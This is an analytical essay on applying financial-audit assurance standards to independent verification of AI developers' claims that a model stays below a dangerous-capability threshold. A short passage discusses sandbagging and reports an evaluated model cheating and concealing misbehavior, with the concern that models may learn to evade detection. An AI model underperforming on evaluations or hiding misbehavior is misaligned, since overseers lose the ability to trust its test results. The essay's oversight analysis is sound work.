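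AI evaluators already use something similar. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its results for the model GPT-5 were not misleading. Sato, writing on METR's behalf on the forum LessWrong, explained that METR removed some of the checklist's details and specific language from its public report. Readers therefore don't know exactly what OpenAI promised. The wording matters because "we are not aware of any contrary result" is a weaker promise than "we searched our records and found no contrary result".

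### Putting figures on the remaining risk

The IAASB divides engagement risk into three parts. **Inherent risk** is how prone the claim is to material error before anyone checks it. **Control risk** is the risk that D's own checks will fail to prevent such an error, or to catch and correct it. **Detection risk** is the risk that V's procedures will miss it. V directly influences only the last of these. The three are often written as a multiplication:

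> engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

V endorses a false claim only if an error arises, D fails to fix it, and V misses it. Each factor must therefore be the chance of that failure given that the earlier ones have happened. The IAASB names the components but doesn't multiply them, and it describes considering risk as a matter of professional judgment, not precise measurement. The multiplication comes from financial auditing, where the Journal of Accountancy's *Risk assessment merits increased auditor focus* gives audit risk as the risk of material misstatement multiplied by detection risk.

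The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, does give some figures. Its version of the formula splits detection risk into one factor for analytical procedures and another for detailed tests. In the PCAOB's example, the target for overall risk is 5%. If inherent risk is at its maximum of 100%, controls miss half of all errors, and analytical procedures miss 30% of those, then the detailed tests can miss about a third of what remains and still meet the target. Elsewhere, the standard gives 5% as a risk level that an auditor might use for a sample of transactions, and 5% to 10% for a sample that tests controls.

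These are examples, and the PCAOB does not define reasonable assurance as 95% certainty, but readers can easily mistake them for rules. In *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, Leslie (1984) observed that the 5% in the AICPA's version of the same table "seems to have become a standard". The PCAOB and IAASB texts give no comparable figure for limited assurance.

The PCAOB's guidance on samples shows what a figure like this can support. Under that guidance, an auditor who will tolerate failures in up to 5% of items and finds none in a sample of 60 may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. If exactly 5% of the items were bad, a random sample of 60 would contain no bad items only about 4.6% of the time. V could check D's grading the same way, by regrading 60 transcripts chosen at random. If V found no mistakes, it would have good evidence that D's experts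 misgraded fewer than 5% of the transcripts, but no evidence about tests that D never ran.

V also has to avoid counting a control twice. Leslie discusses the objection that inherent risk and control risk are not independent, and suggests judging inherent risk together with the controls that prevent errors. He compares a financial firm that holds billions of dollars in securities with a company that makes concrete supports weighing at least two tons. Guards and vaults greatly reduce the risk of theft at the financial firm, but would barely reduce it at the concrete company, where theft is unlikely anyway. Similarly, V should give D little credit for double-grading a test that a computer could have graded perfectly.

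### After a clean report

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose inherent risk is 0.6 and control risk is 0.5. The chance that D's safety claim is wrong before V begins is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Suppose V would miss half of all errors in limited assurance work (a detection risk of 0.5) and one in six in reasonable assurance work. Multiplying the 30% by each detection risk gives an engagement risk of 15% for limited assurance and 5% for reasonable assurance.

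These figures are the chance, before V starts work, that D's claim is wrong *and* V misses the error. Someone reading a clean report already knows that V found no error, so they need the chance that the claim is wrong given that result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives that chance.

Imagine 1,000 safety claims like D's, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Assume that V never raises a false alarm, so all 700 correct claims get clean reports. With limited assurance, V also misses 150 of the wrong claims. It therefore issues 850 clean reports, of which 150, or 17.6%, endorse a false claim. With reasonable assurance, V misses only 50 wrong claims and issues 750 clean reports, so 6.7% of them are mistaken. If *p* is the chance that the claim was wrong at the start and *d* is the detection risk, the general formula is:

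> chance the claim is wrong after a clean report = *pd* / (*pd* + 1 − *p*)

Assuming no false alarms makes the results slightly too favorable. If V wrongly objected to a tenth of correct claims, the figures would rise to 19.2% and 7.4%. The PCAOB treats false alarms mainly as a source of wasted effort, because an auditor who doubts a correct figure will usually do more work and find that it is correct.

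The starting risk makes a much bigger difference. Leslie used Bayes' rule to criticize the multiplication that the AICPA had adopted. In his example, controls and audit procedures together miss 3% of material errors. If the initial chance of an error is 25%, multiplication gives a final risk of 0.75% and Bayes' rule gives a similar 0.99%. If the initial chance is 90%, multiplication gives 2.7% but Bayes' rule gives 21%. A verifier who does the same work on two models should therefore be less confident about the one that was initially more likely to be dangerous. If M's predecessor came close to T, V needs more evidence to sign the same sentence about M.

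The example also depends on what D does when it catches an error. The 30% figure holds only if D always ends up with an accurate safety claim, perhaps by retraining M until it is below T. D might instead announce that M crosses T. In that case, D would start with 1,000 draft safety claims, 600 of them wrong, and withdraw the 300 errors it caught. V would then check the remaining 700, of which 300 (43%) would be wrong. The chance of error after a clean report would be 27% for limited assurance and 11% for reasonable assurance.

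Another simplification is that V is equally likely to catch every error. Leslie notes that real errors come in all sizes. He considers a case in which the true error is equally likely to be one dollar above or one dollar below the level that matters. After a clean sample, the chance that it is above remains almost 50%, because a sample can't distinguish two amounts so close together. The same problem arises when a model is almost exactly at T, and more thorough auditing helps only if the tests can measure such a small difference.

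### Errors that no procedure detects

So far, V could have caught any error by working harder. Now suppose that a fifth of the possible errors would escape every procedure V has. The most likely cause is weak elicitation, meaning the tests fail to draw out M's full ability. M might cross T with a better prompt or better tools that nobody has found yet. D's low score would be genuine, and its staff could answer every question honestly. V would rerun the tests in the same way and get the same low score.

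In the example, 60 of the 300 wrong claims now contain invisible errors, and V misses all of them. It still catches half or five-sixths of the other 240.

| Out of 1,000 safety claims | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | V catches every visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No invisible errors** | | | |
| Wrong claims with a clean report | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| All clean reports | 850 | 750 | 700 |
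| Chance the claim is wrong after a clean report | 17.6% | 6.7% | 0% |
| **A fifth of errors invisible** | | | |
| Wrong claims with a clean report | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| All clean reports | 880 | 800 | 760 |
| Chance the claim is wrong after a clean report | 20.5% | 12.5% | 7.9% |

The invisible errors nearly double the risk after a reasonable assurance report, but add only about three percentage points to the risk after a limited assurance report. Even if V caught every visible error, the remaining risk would be 7.9%, which is higher than the 6.7% that reasonable assurance seemed to leave before the invisible errors were included. No amount of work by V could bring engagement risk down to 5%, because the invisible errors alone account for 6%.

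More work of the same kind reduces what the PCAOB calls sampling risk, the risk that the items V checked differ from the ones it didn't. The remaining risk is nonsampling risk. The PCAOB explains that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a material error if it is the wrong procedure. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books does not reliably reveal debts missing from the books. Similarly, V could rerun all of D's tests a hundred times and learn M's score on them very precisely without learning whether better tests would have produced a higher score.

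The PCAOB's risk formula assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, which the PCAOB considers achievable through factors such as adequate planning and supervision. That seems fair for a company's accounts, since auditors have long known which procedures find which errors. But an AI safety claim may need a test that nobody has invented, and better supervision at V's firm can't supply one. The formula therefore leaves out what may be the largest risk in such a claim.

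V would do better to look for a different kind of evidence. According to the IAASB, consistent evidence from different sources or of a different nature ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items taken separately. V could hire specialists to work on the problem with their own prompts and tools, or train M further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. If this work reduced the invisible share of errors from a fifth to a tenth, the risk after a reasonable assurance report would fall from 12.5% to 9.7%. If V instead kept to its old methods and halved the number of visible errors it missed, the risk would fall only to 10.3%.

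In practice V doesn't know what share of errors is invisible. It can learn something from past cases where users got a model to do more after release than the developer had in testing, but those cases include only the errors that someone eventually found. V can still say which methods it tried, but it should be wary of reporting a figure like 12.5% as if someone had measured it.

### When the developer claims danger

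A much smaller share of errors should go undetected if D claims that M *does* cross T. That claim is wrong if M only appeared to reach the threshold, perhaps because the answers had leaked into its training data, a grader was too generous, or a staff member helped it. Most of these mistakes leave traces in the transcripts and records, and weak elicitation cannot produce a false demonstration of ability.

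Financial auditors also treat these two directions differently. They can check that recorded items are genuine by starting from the company's books. To find missing items, according to the PCAOB, they have to start from a source that would include them. For example, they might sample shipping documents to look for sales the company never recorded. V can check a danger claim by starting from the demonstration in D's file. For a safety claim, V might start from D's computing logs and trace each test run to the final report. This could uncover a test that D left out of the report, but not one that D never ran.

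A danger claim is also probably less likely to be wrong before V checks it, because it brings D extra costs and scrutiny. Suppose the initial chance of error is 10%, no errors are invisible, and V's detection risks are unchanged. After a clean report, the chance that the danger claim is wrong is 5.3% for limited assurance and 1.8% for reasonable assurance.

False alarms, however, become more serious. If V's staff are worse at prompting than D's, they may fail to reproduce a genuine demonstration and wrongly object to a true danger claim. People might then take a dangerous model for a safe one. Engagement risk covers only claims that are materially misstated, so V would need to track this risk separately. If V can't reproduce D's result, it should check the original transcripts before concluding that D was mistaken.

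### When someone is hiding the truth

Deliberate deception also makes the calculation unreliable, because it can weaken several protections at once. If D's managers want to hide a bad result, they can override the controls that should have caught it and keep the evidence from V. Suppose that D's controls in the original example correct nothing, so control risk rises from 0.5 to 1 and 600 of 1,000 safety claims are wrong. If V still misses only one error in six, the chance that a claim is wrong after a reasonable assurance report rises from 6.7% to 20%. If the deception also makes V miss half of the errors, the chance rises to 43%.

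At both levels, the IAASB requires V to ask D whether it knows of any actual, suspected or alleged intentional misstatement. A dishonest executive can say no, though an honest employee might give a different answer. Limited assurance is particularly exposed to this problem because it relies more on inquiry, and a dishonest company controls its own answers more easily than anything else V might examine. Tests that V chooses itself and evidence from people who don't depend on D are more reliable. The PCAOB notes that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader rethink than an honest error does, so if V discovered a deception, it would have to reconsider everything it had accepted from the same people, not just the one false number.

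Even if D's staff are honest, M might also deliberately underperform on the tests, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Rerunning the tests wouldn't help, because M could underperform again. METR checked GPT-5 for sandbagging by having an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less bad behavior, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A verifier without that access would have to count sandbagging among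 the errors it cannot detect.

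## What does the verifier say when something is wrong or evidence is refused?

V uses the level of assurance to show how much work it did and the type of conclusion to show what it found. At either level, V can give a clean conclusion or one of three modified ones. Readers can easily confuse level with conclusion because "limited" and "qualified" both sound like caveats. A clean limited assurance report means V did less work and noticed nothing wrong. A qualified reasonable assurance report means V did more work but found a problem, or a gap in the evidence, that affects only part of the claim.

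Limited assurance doesn't allow V to be more lenient about errors. The IAASB bases materiality on what users need to know, so an error is equally material under limited and reasonable assurance. V also reports a serious error in the same words at both levels. In the IAASB's sample conclusions, a practitioner who rejects a claim writes that the statement "does not present fairly" the matter in question.

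### Four conclusions and a way out

An **unmodified** conclusion is clean. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, auditors of US listed companies call it "unqualified". A **qualified** conclusion is clean "except for" a matter that V describes. In an **adverse** conclusion, V rejects the claim. In a **disclaimer**, V declines to give a conclusion because it couldn't get enough evidence. Where the law allows, V can also withdraw from the engagement and issue no conclusion.

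V chooses among these based on whether it has found a misstatement or is missing evidence, and on how much of the claim the problem affects. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, the standard for modified opinions in financial audits, presents the choice as a grid. The rules in ISAE 3000 lead to the same results.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **V has found a misstatement** | Qualified | Adverse |
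| **V can't get enough evidence** | Qualified | Disclaimer, or withdrawal |

The PCAOB's *AS 3105* has the same three departures from a clean opinion.

Auditors call an effect "pervasive" if it isn't confined to specific parts of the claim, if it is confined to parts that make up a substantial proportion of the claim, or if it concerns a disclosure fundamental to users' understanding. This definition is still current, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept it in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

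This leaves little room for a qualified conclusion on "M does not cross T". A company's accounts have hundreds of lines, and an auditor can reject the inventory figure while accepting the rest. D's claim is a single sentence that is either true or false. If an error is large enough to put M on the other side of T, V has to give an adverse conclusion. If the missing evidence could show that M crosses T, V has to disclaim or withdraw.

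A qualified conclusion is more useful for a longer report in which D lists its tests, scores and methods as well as the overall finding. Suppose D compared M's score on one test with scores that other models got under different conditions, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and then refused to correct the comparison. V could accept the report except for that comparison, if the threshold finding didn't depend on it.

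Small differences in wording show which row of the grid V is in. Under ISA 705, an auditor who has found an error writes "except for the effects" of the matter, and one who lacks evidence writes "except for the *possible* effects". The IAASB rules out "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. A company's press office might suggest a sentence such as "V agrees with D, subject to the limits of the available evidence", but it would therefore fail as a qualified conclusion.

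An adverse opinion requires as much evidence as a clean one, because the auditor has to know that the claim is wrong. A disclaimer means the auditor doesn't know whether it is. But V can't use a disclaimer to avoid mentioning an error it found, because the IAASB requires V to describe both the missing evidence and any material misstatement it knows of.

ISA 705 also provides for a disclaimer when, in "extremely rare circumstances", an auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot form an opinion because the uncertainties could interact. This may be less rare for AI. V might have good evidence about how generously D's experts graded, how much the model refused, and how much better it could do with improved prompts, but no sound way to combine the three into a judgment about T.

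V may also discover partway through the work that T is too vague to apply. The IAASB tells practitioners to consider withdrawing in that case. If they continue, they must modify their conclusion, and if the unsuitable criteria are likely to mislead users, they issue either a qualified or an adverse conclusion.

### Emphasis is not a qualification

V can use the IAASB's "emphasis of matter" paragraph to draw attention to something without objecting to it. The paragraph points to information in D's claim that is fundamental to users' understanding. V must state that the conclusion is not modified in respect of that matter.

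For example, Anthropic wrote that it held its September judgment on novel weapons "with some uncertainty". A verifier who agreed with the judgment but thought readers might miss those words could repeat them in an emphasis paragraph. The conclusion would stay clean because Anthropic had already disclosed the uncertainty and the verifier had no objection to how it did so.

An emphasis paragraph can refer only to what D has presented or disclosed, so V can't use one to hint at a problem that D has kept secret. If D left out something that users need, the omission may be a misstatement, and V has to consider a qualified or adverse conclusion. V can use an "other matter" paragraph for information that isn't in D's claim, but only if it helps users understand the engagement, V's responsibilities or the report.

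As an exception, V can give a clean conclusion when D openly admits that its finding departs from the published criteria, perhaps because it skipped a required test. V can do this only if the terms of the engagement specifically require it to word its conclusion around D's statement, which is accurate because it includes the admission. V then adds an emphasis paragraph about the departure, but someone who sees only "clean report" would wrongly think the finding met the criteria. V could avoid this by refusing such terms. It would then give a qualified or adverse conclusion about M and the criteria.

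Financial auditors have some experience with emphasis paragraphs, but readers may not. Auditors of US public companies have not widely used them, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditor Reporting COVID 19 Considerations* (2020). The paper suggested they might be appropriate when a company had properly disclosed substantial doubt about its survival and the auditor accepted that management's plans dealt with the problem.

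### Rules for missing evidence

When auditors can't get enough suitable evidence, they call it a scope limitation. It can arise by accident, from the timing of the work, or because D prevents V from doing something V considers necessary. If V can't extend its work or get the evidence another way, it can't give a clean conclusion, even if it saw no sign of an error.

Missing one procedure isn't necessarily a scope limitation. The PCAOB's *AI 23* discusses auditors who can't watch a company count its stock because of the timing of their work. If they can satisfy themselves about the stock in another way, there is no significant limitation. Similarly, if V arrives after D has finished testing M, V can't watch those tests but may be able to rerun them.

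How V should respond to a real limitation depends on when it arises. If D proposes terms that V believes will lead to a disclaimer, the IAASB forbids V from accepting the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires V to do so. Without this rule, D could announce that it had hired an independent verifier while ensuring that the verifier could never reach a conclusion.

If D imposes the limit after V has started a financial audit, the IAASB prescribes a sequence:

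1. V asks D's management to remove the limit.
2. If management refuses, V tells the board (unless the same people run the company) and looks for other ways to get the evidence.
3. If there are none, V gives a qualified opinion where the possible effects are material but not pervasive.
4. Where they could be pervasive, and a qualification would not convey how serious the situation is, V withdraws if it can and disclaims if it can't.

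An auditor who has almost finished may disclaim and explain why before withdrawing. ISAE 3000 is less prescriptive, but it has the same outcomes.

If V can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance, it can't switch to limited assurance instead. The IAASB states that a lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason for switching. A change may be justified if users' needs have changed or someone misunderstood what kind of engagement it was, but even then V can't disregard the evidence it has already gathered.

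This rule is especially valuable for secret findings. Without it, D could block V's most important test, and V could still sign a clean limited assurance report. The public would assume the lower level of assurance had been chosen and wouldn't know that D had blocked the test.

But the rule has a gap. D and V can agree on limited assurance from the start because both know D won't provide much evidence. V must still expect to get the evidence a limited conclusion needs and to reach a meaningful level of assurance, but both tests depend heavily on V's judgment. A public report could close most of the gap by stating who chose the level and whether D had refused any access before V accepted the job.

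### D withholds the raw transcripts

Suppose D gives V the scores for a safety claim but not the transcripts of M's answers. Experts graded those answers, and without the transcripts V can't tell whether they graded them properly.

V should first look for a more secure way to see the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work at the company's premises, and splitting sensitive material among auditors. If V can read the transcripts in a locked room at D's office, there may be no scope limitation. V might also rerun the tests and have its own experts grade the new answers.

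If D's proposed terms rule out all of this, V should refuse the engagement. If D withdraws access later, V's response depends on how much the finding relies on the missing transcripts. If they are the main evidence that M falls below T, V should withdraw from the engagement or disclaim a conclusion. If D withholds transcripts from only one of several tests, and the others are enough to support the finding, V could give a qualified conclusion on D's full report.

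D's reason for refusing doesn't change this. V still hasn't seen the evidence, even if D sincerely fears a leak and V agrees that the fear is reasonable. The reason does matter to whether V should suspect D of hiding something.

### D bars a test without safeguards

AI developers can often provide a version of a model without the filters and refusal training that stop it from answering dangerous questions. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need such versions to establish an upper bound on a system's risk. Suppose D lets V test only the version that customers will use.

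If D claims that the underlying model lacks the capability described in T, this is a serious limitation. M may refuse questions it could have answered, and how refusals are scored can decide the result, as the two scores for GPT-Rosalind-6 showed. Unless V has other evidence of what M can do, it should disclaim or withdraw.

If D claims only that M *with its safeguards on* does not cross T, testing the public version may be enough. But D shouldn't replace the broad claim with the narrow one just because V couldn't verify the broad one. V would need a reasonable justification for changing the terms, and it should check that the narrow claim still meets users' needs. The narrow claim might satisfy a customer, but it would not satisfy a government worried about theft of the model, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

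For a danger claim, V may not need the barred test. If M crosses T even with its safeguards on, it would probably cross T without them too. The same refusal by D can therefore prevent a clean conclusion on a safety claim without affecting a danger claim.

### D allows three days

Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose typically takes a few weeks. If D offers only three days from the start, V almost certainly cannot obtain reasonable assurance on the claim "M does not cross T", so it should decline that job. It could instead offer limited assurance on a narrower claim, such as that D copied its benchmark scores correctly into the system card, or perform agreed-upon procedures.

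If D instead agreed to six weeks and then moved the release forward, D has imposed a limitation partway through, and V should ask for the time back. If D refuses and the missing work could change the finding, V should withdraw or disclaim. The rule against downgrading prevents V from switching to limited assurance, even though V could probably finish that smaller job by Friday.

A short deadline can also be nobody's fault, as when a computing cluster fails and V loses two weeks. V still lacks the evidence, so the conclusion doesn't improve, but V has less reason to distrust D.

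### Can V assume the worst?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 and the PCAOB's equivalent as established practice. In court, an adverse inference means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who withheld it.

That goes further than the auditing rules. Under ISA 705, a refusal leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer of opinion or withdrawal from the audit. A refusal alone doesn't lead to an adverse opinion, because the auditor hasn't obtained evidence that the accounts are wrong. The IAASB says that limits imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. V can therefore become more suspicious of everything D says, but it can't declare that M crosses T just because D withheld evidence.

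If the worst result of a refusal is "we could not form a conclusion", a developer with a damaging file may prefer refusing to receiving an adverse report. That is a good reason to be harsher in AI, but if V announced a danger it hadn't found, readers could no longer trust its adverse conclusions to reflect evidence. A specific disclaimer is better. ISA 705 requires the auditor to give the reasons for the missing evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list and explain exclusions, including denial of access. V could truthfully write "D refused to let us test M without safeguards", which D would find hard to use as publicity. Regulators could also decide to treat M as if it crossed T until D gave access, without V having to claim that it does.

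### What a bad report reveals about the model

Investors can take an adverse conclusion on a company's accounts as a reason to distrust the accounts, but a would-be attacker might also use an adverse conclusion on "M does not cross T" to decide which model to try. V can reveal this even if it keeps every prompt and transcript secret, because D's claim can only be true or false.

However, an adverse conclusion doesn't always mean that M is dangerous. In one IAASB example, a practitioner discovers that applying the criteria produces biased information, and an adverse conclusion is appropriate if the bias is material and pervasive. V might similarly reject D's statement because D's scoring was badly biased, without having established M's true score. METR likewise found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, but did not find the conclusion false. V should state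 in its report whether it found M dangerous or only found fault with D's statement, because readers will otherwise assume that M is dangerous.

If V rejects D's danger claim that M crosses T, people may conclude that M is safe and relax their precautions. V should therefore say whether it found M to be below T or only found D's demonstration unconvincing.

A disclaimer can reveal something about M, depending on why D refused access. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models cross T, and developers refuse access to 5% of the models below T and 40% of those above it. That makes 4 refusals below T and 8 above it, so two-thirds of the disclaimers concern a model above T. If developers refused equally often in both groups, a fifth would. D could remove most of this signal by setting the rules for V's access before it knows M's results.

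Withdrawal is harder to interpret because there may be no report, so an outsider can't easily distinguish a verifier who resigned in protest from one D never hired. The IAASB notes that financial auditors may have a legal or professional duty to tell regulators or owners about a withdrawal. AI verifiers could partly make up for the lack of such a rule by announcing each engagement when it starts and reporting how it ended. If the public already knows that V was examining M, a short disclaimer would usually serve the public better than silence.

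### Would the public see only clean reports?

Clean, or unmodified, opinions are the norm in financial auditing. The university lecture slides *Auditors' Reports* describe them as the most common of the four types, but the slides give no rate and are weak evidence of how rare the others are. Still, the pattern is unsurprising given how audits work. An auditor who expects to modify an opinion must warn the company's board, which gives the company a chance to supply more information. A company that accepts the objection will often prefer to correct its accounts. The modified opinions that reach the public therefore come from problems that the company couldn't or wouldn't fix.

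Brundage and colleagues expect something similar in AI. They mostly give examples of favorable conclusions because auditors and companies would work together and could fix problems before publication. Companies could also comment on draft findings, with safeguards against undue influence.

This is mostly good for public safety. If V finds that M crosses T, it is better for D to strengthen its safeguards before potential attackers read about it. But the public loses information about how reliable D's own work is. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 safety claims were wrong, and V caught 250 of the errors under reasonable assurance. If D fixes all 250, either by correcting the claim or by changing the model, the public sees 1,000 clean reports, of which 50 are wrong. The error rate falls from 30% to 5%, but outsiders can't see that V caught errors in a quarter of D's drafts. If D later releases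 a model without hiring V, readers will trust D's unsupported claims too much.

Whether V should issue a clean report after a fix depends on what D changed. If D changes "M does not cross T" to "M crosses T", the public gets the right answer. If D retrains M, V has to test it again, preferably with questions that D hasn't seen. Otherwise, D might train M to fail only the questions that exposed the problem, leaving the underlying ability intact. If D rewrites T so that M falls below it, the report may be clean under the new criteria even though the danger is unchanged.

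V could preserve some of the lost information without modifying its conclusion. It could state in an "other matter" paragraph that D made a material correction after V objected, and whether the correction changed the claim, the model or the threshold. V would not need to describe the biological problem. Verifiers could also publish how many draft claims they examined each year, how many needed material corrections, and how many engagements ended in a disclaimer or withdrawal. With only a few developers and verifiers, even these totals might identify a particular model, so V may have to combine figures from several years or companies.

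## Can a report be public when the evidence, methods or criteria are secret?

Auditors routinely publish opinions on evidence that readers never see, but readers can't understand an opinion without knowing the criteria behind it. If D announces that M is below threshold T but won't say what T is, V could check every transcript and still have nothing to tell the public.

The IAASB requires that intended users have access to the criteria. D can meet this requirement by publishing them, including them in its statement, or letting V print them in the report. The IAASB also accepts criteria that everyone understands, such as measuring time in hours and minutes, but no biological threshold is that familiar. If D won't disclose T, V can't accept the job as an assurance engagement unless a law requires V to, and even then V can't claim to have followed the standard.

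### Which secrets count as criteria?

V has to decide which of D's secrets are criteria and which are only tools for applying them. The test questions are tools, since readers can understand the result without seeing them. The scoring rule is closer to a criterion, because readers need it to interpret the result.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives another example of how much a scoring rule can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a biology test when they had to pick one right answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to find every right answer. On nearly the same questions, o3 then did clearly better than o1, scoring 44% to o1's 35%.

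The IAASB suggests that V's report may need to disclose which method D used where the criteria allow a choice, how D interpreted the criteria, and whether D has changed its methods. D can usually publish all of this without revealing any of the questions. The IAASB also rejects hedged phrases such as "in substantial compliance with the requirements" because they may mislead, so D couldn't say that M's results are "broadly consistent with" being below T.

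### Do published thresholds qualify?

T can be public and still be unsuitable as a criterion. The IAASB excludes "vague descriptions of expectations" and sets five requirements for suitable criteria. The table applies these requirements to two kinds of threshold that developers already use: a sentence describing a dangerous ability, such as Anthropic's CB-2, and a pass mark on a single test, such as OpenAI's 80%.

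| Criteria must be | What the IAASB means | A described ability | A pass mark on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | They help users make decisions | Good, because it names the ability people fear | Weaker, because a high score may not translate into real help |
| Complete | They omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Poor without a list of tests and a scoring rule | Poor, because it covers only some of the skills |
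| Reliable | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results | Poor, because experts can disagree about who could replace a leading specialist | Good once D fixes the scoring rule |
| Neutral | They are free from bias | Uncertain, because D writes the sentence | Uncertain, because D chooses the mark |
| Understandable | Users can understand the result | Good | Fair, because few readers know what 80% represents |

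Neither kind is suitable alone for the claim "M does not cross T", but they have opposite weaknesses. D could combine them by describing the ability, naming the types of test that measure it, setting a mark for each, and stating how many marks M must reach to cross T. According to Reed and colleagues, Anthropic's spring 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 gave a threshold for each test but would have been clearer if it had also said how different results would combine into a higher or lower finding. Without such a rule, D could look at the scores first and then decide which ones matter.

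Neutrality is harder to fix. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to users' needs and come from either a law or a recognized body of experts that follows a transparent process. It does not presume this of a threshold that D writes for itself. When criteria are specially written, the IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users, or whoever hires V, to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. A regulator's acknowledgement would be meaningful evidence that a biological threshold is suitable, but D's own would add little.

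The IAASB accepts that two sets of suitable criteria can produce different results. In its example, one company measures customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases. The old and new wordings of Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold could both be suitable, so V's report has to identify the exact version of T that D used.

### Checking the report instead of the model

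V could instead examine the more modest claim that D has reported its tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides criteria for this in a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. The items cover, for example, how many questions a test has, how its designers checked the answer key, which version of the model took it, which safeguards were on, and how human experts performed. Each item has a written minimum for half credit and further requirements for full credit.

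STREAM does well on understandability and fairly well on reliability. McCaslin and colleagues asked five people to use a draft to score two developers' reports, then reworded items based on their feedback. When Reed and colleagues applied the finished version, two analysts scored most of the evaluations separately, then settled their differences with a third, occasionally by majority vote. Reed and colleagues still think reasonable observers could disagree with some of the scores.

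STREAM is also more neutral than a threshold D writes for itself. Its authors work independently or at research and evaluation organizations, and AI companies were among those who commented on drafts. But V probably couldn't treat STREAM as established criteria, because its authors call it a first version and expect to revise it.

STREAM's main limits are completeness and relevance. The first version covers benchmarks but not red-teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, or studies that compare people working with and without a model's help. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. If V concluded that "D's report meets STREAM in all material respects", readers would know that D had described its tests well, but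 not that M is below T.

STREAM lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if the developer's report confirms that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation about it. The developer can also publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

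Such an attestation could range from "we received the file" to "we checked the file and agree with D's description of it". The accountants' two levels of assurance would help the attesting party say how much checking it had done.

Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they list, 16 were met at least in part by one or more of the reports. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what results would have led to a different conclusion.

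Security probably explains some of these gaps, but Reed and colleagues would have accepted a third party's attestation in place of details withheld for security reasons. Their sample is small and old by AI standards, and they thought reporting was improving. Even so, a developer could state what would have changed its conclusion without revealing anything dangerous, and V needs that statement to judge a safety claim.

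### Less assurance can require more disclosure

Limited assurance ordinarily calls for a fuller summary of V's work than reasonable assurance does, so a verifier who has done less work on a hazardous subject may have to publish more about that work. The IAASB suggests that V may also need to list procedures it did *not* perform but that readers would expect for reasonable assurance. It adds that V might give more detail at either level if no specialized standard covers the subject, as is the case for AI and biology.

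How much this costs depends on the kind of detail. Suppose V writes:

> We made inquiries of D's staff and performed the other procedures we considered necessary.

This is safe to publish but nearly useless. The IAASB warns against summaries so brief that they are ambiguous, as well as those that are "overstated or embellished". By contrast, V could write:

> Four of us, including two biologists who have never worked for D, spent 15 days at D's offices. We interviewed nine of its staff and compared M's scores with those of D's previous model. We read 80 of the 1,200 transcripts, chosen at random, and regraded 30. We did not rerun any tests or check that D's records include every test it ran.

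A reader can now see that V did a modest amount of work and where it stopped. An attacker learns almost nothing, because V describes only who did the work, how much they did and what kind it was.

Details about the subject are much riskier. If V names the areas of biology it examined and those it skipped, an attacker learns where errors or weak safeguards are most likely to remain. If V explains which prompts overcame M's refusals, it gives instructions for misuse. These details help experts judge V's work, but most readers don't need them.

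Limited assurance makes one of these disclosures hard to avoid. V focuses on the areas where a misstatement is likely, so fully explaining its choices would point to the weakest parts of D's finding. V can reduce this risk by describing the weak area by method instead of by topic. For example, V could write "We concentrated on answers graded by experts", which is informative but doesn't reveal what the answers were about.

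A summary is too general for limited assurance if a much less thorough verifier could have signed it, as when the same words would fit both three days of interviews and two months of regrading. Most summaries should be able to pass this test without revealing secrets, so informing readers and protecting secrets conflict less than the rule suggests.

If D objects even to publishing the number of transcripts V read, V has three reasonable options. It can restrict the report to people who may see a fuller account, offer a conclusion on a narrower claim, or do enough work for reasonable assurance, for which a shorter summary is usually sufficient. Readers of a shorter summary have to trust V more, so it matters whether anyone inspects V's files.

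### One examination, two reports

Accountants already write separate reports for different audiences. When criteria serve a specific purpose, such as a regulator's own rules, the IAASB requires the practitioner to warn readers that the result may not suit other purposes. The practitioner may also restrict who can receive or use the report. A practitioner can therefore report against criteria that only some people have seen, such as the terms of a contract, as long as the report's intended users have seen them.

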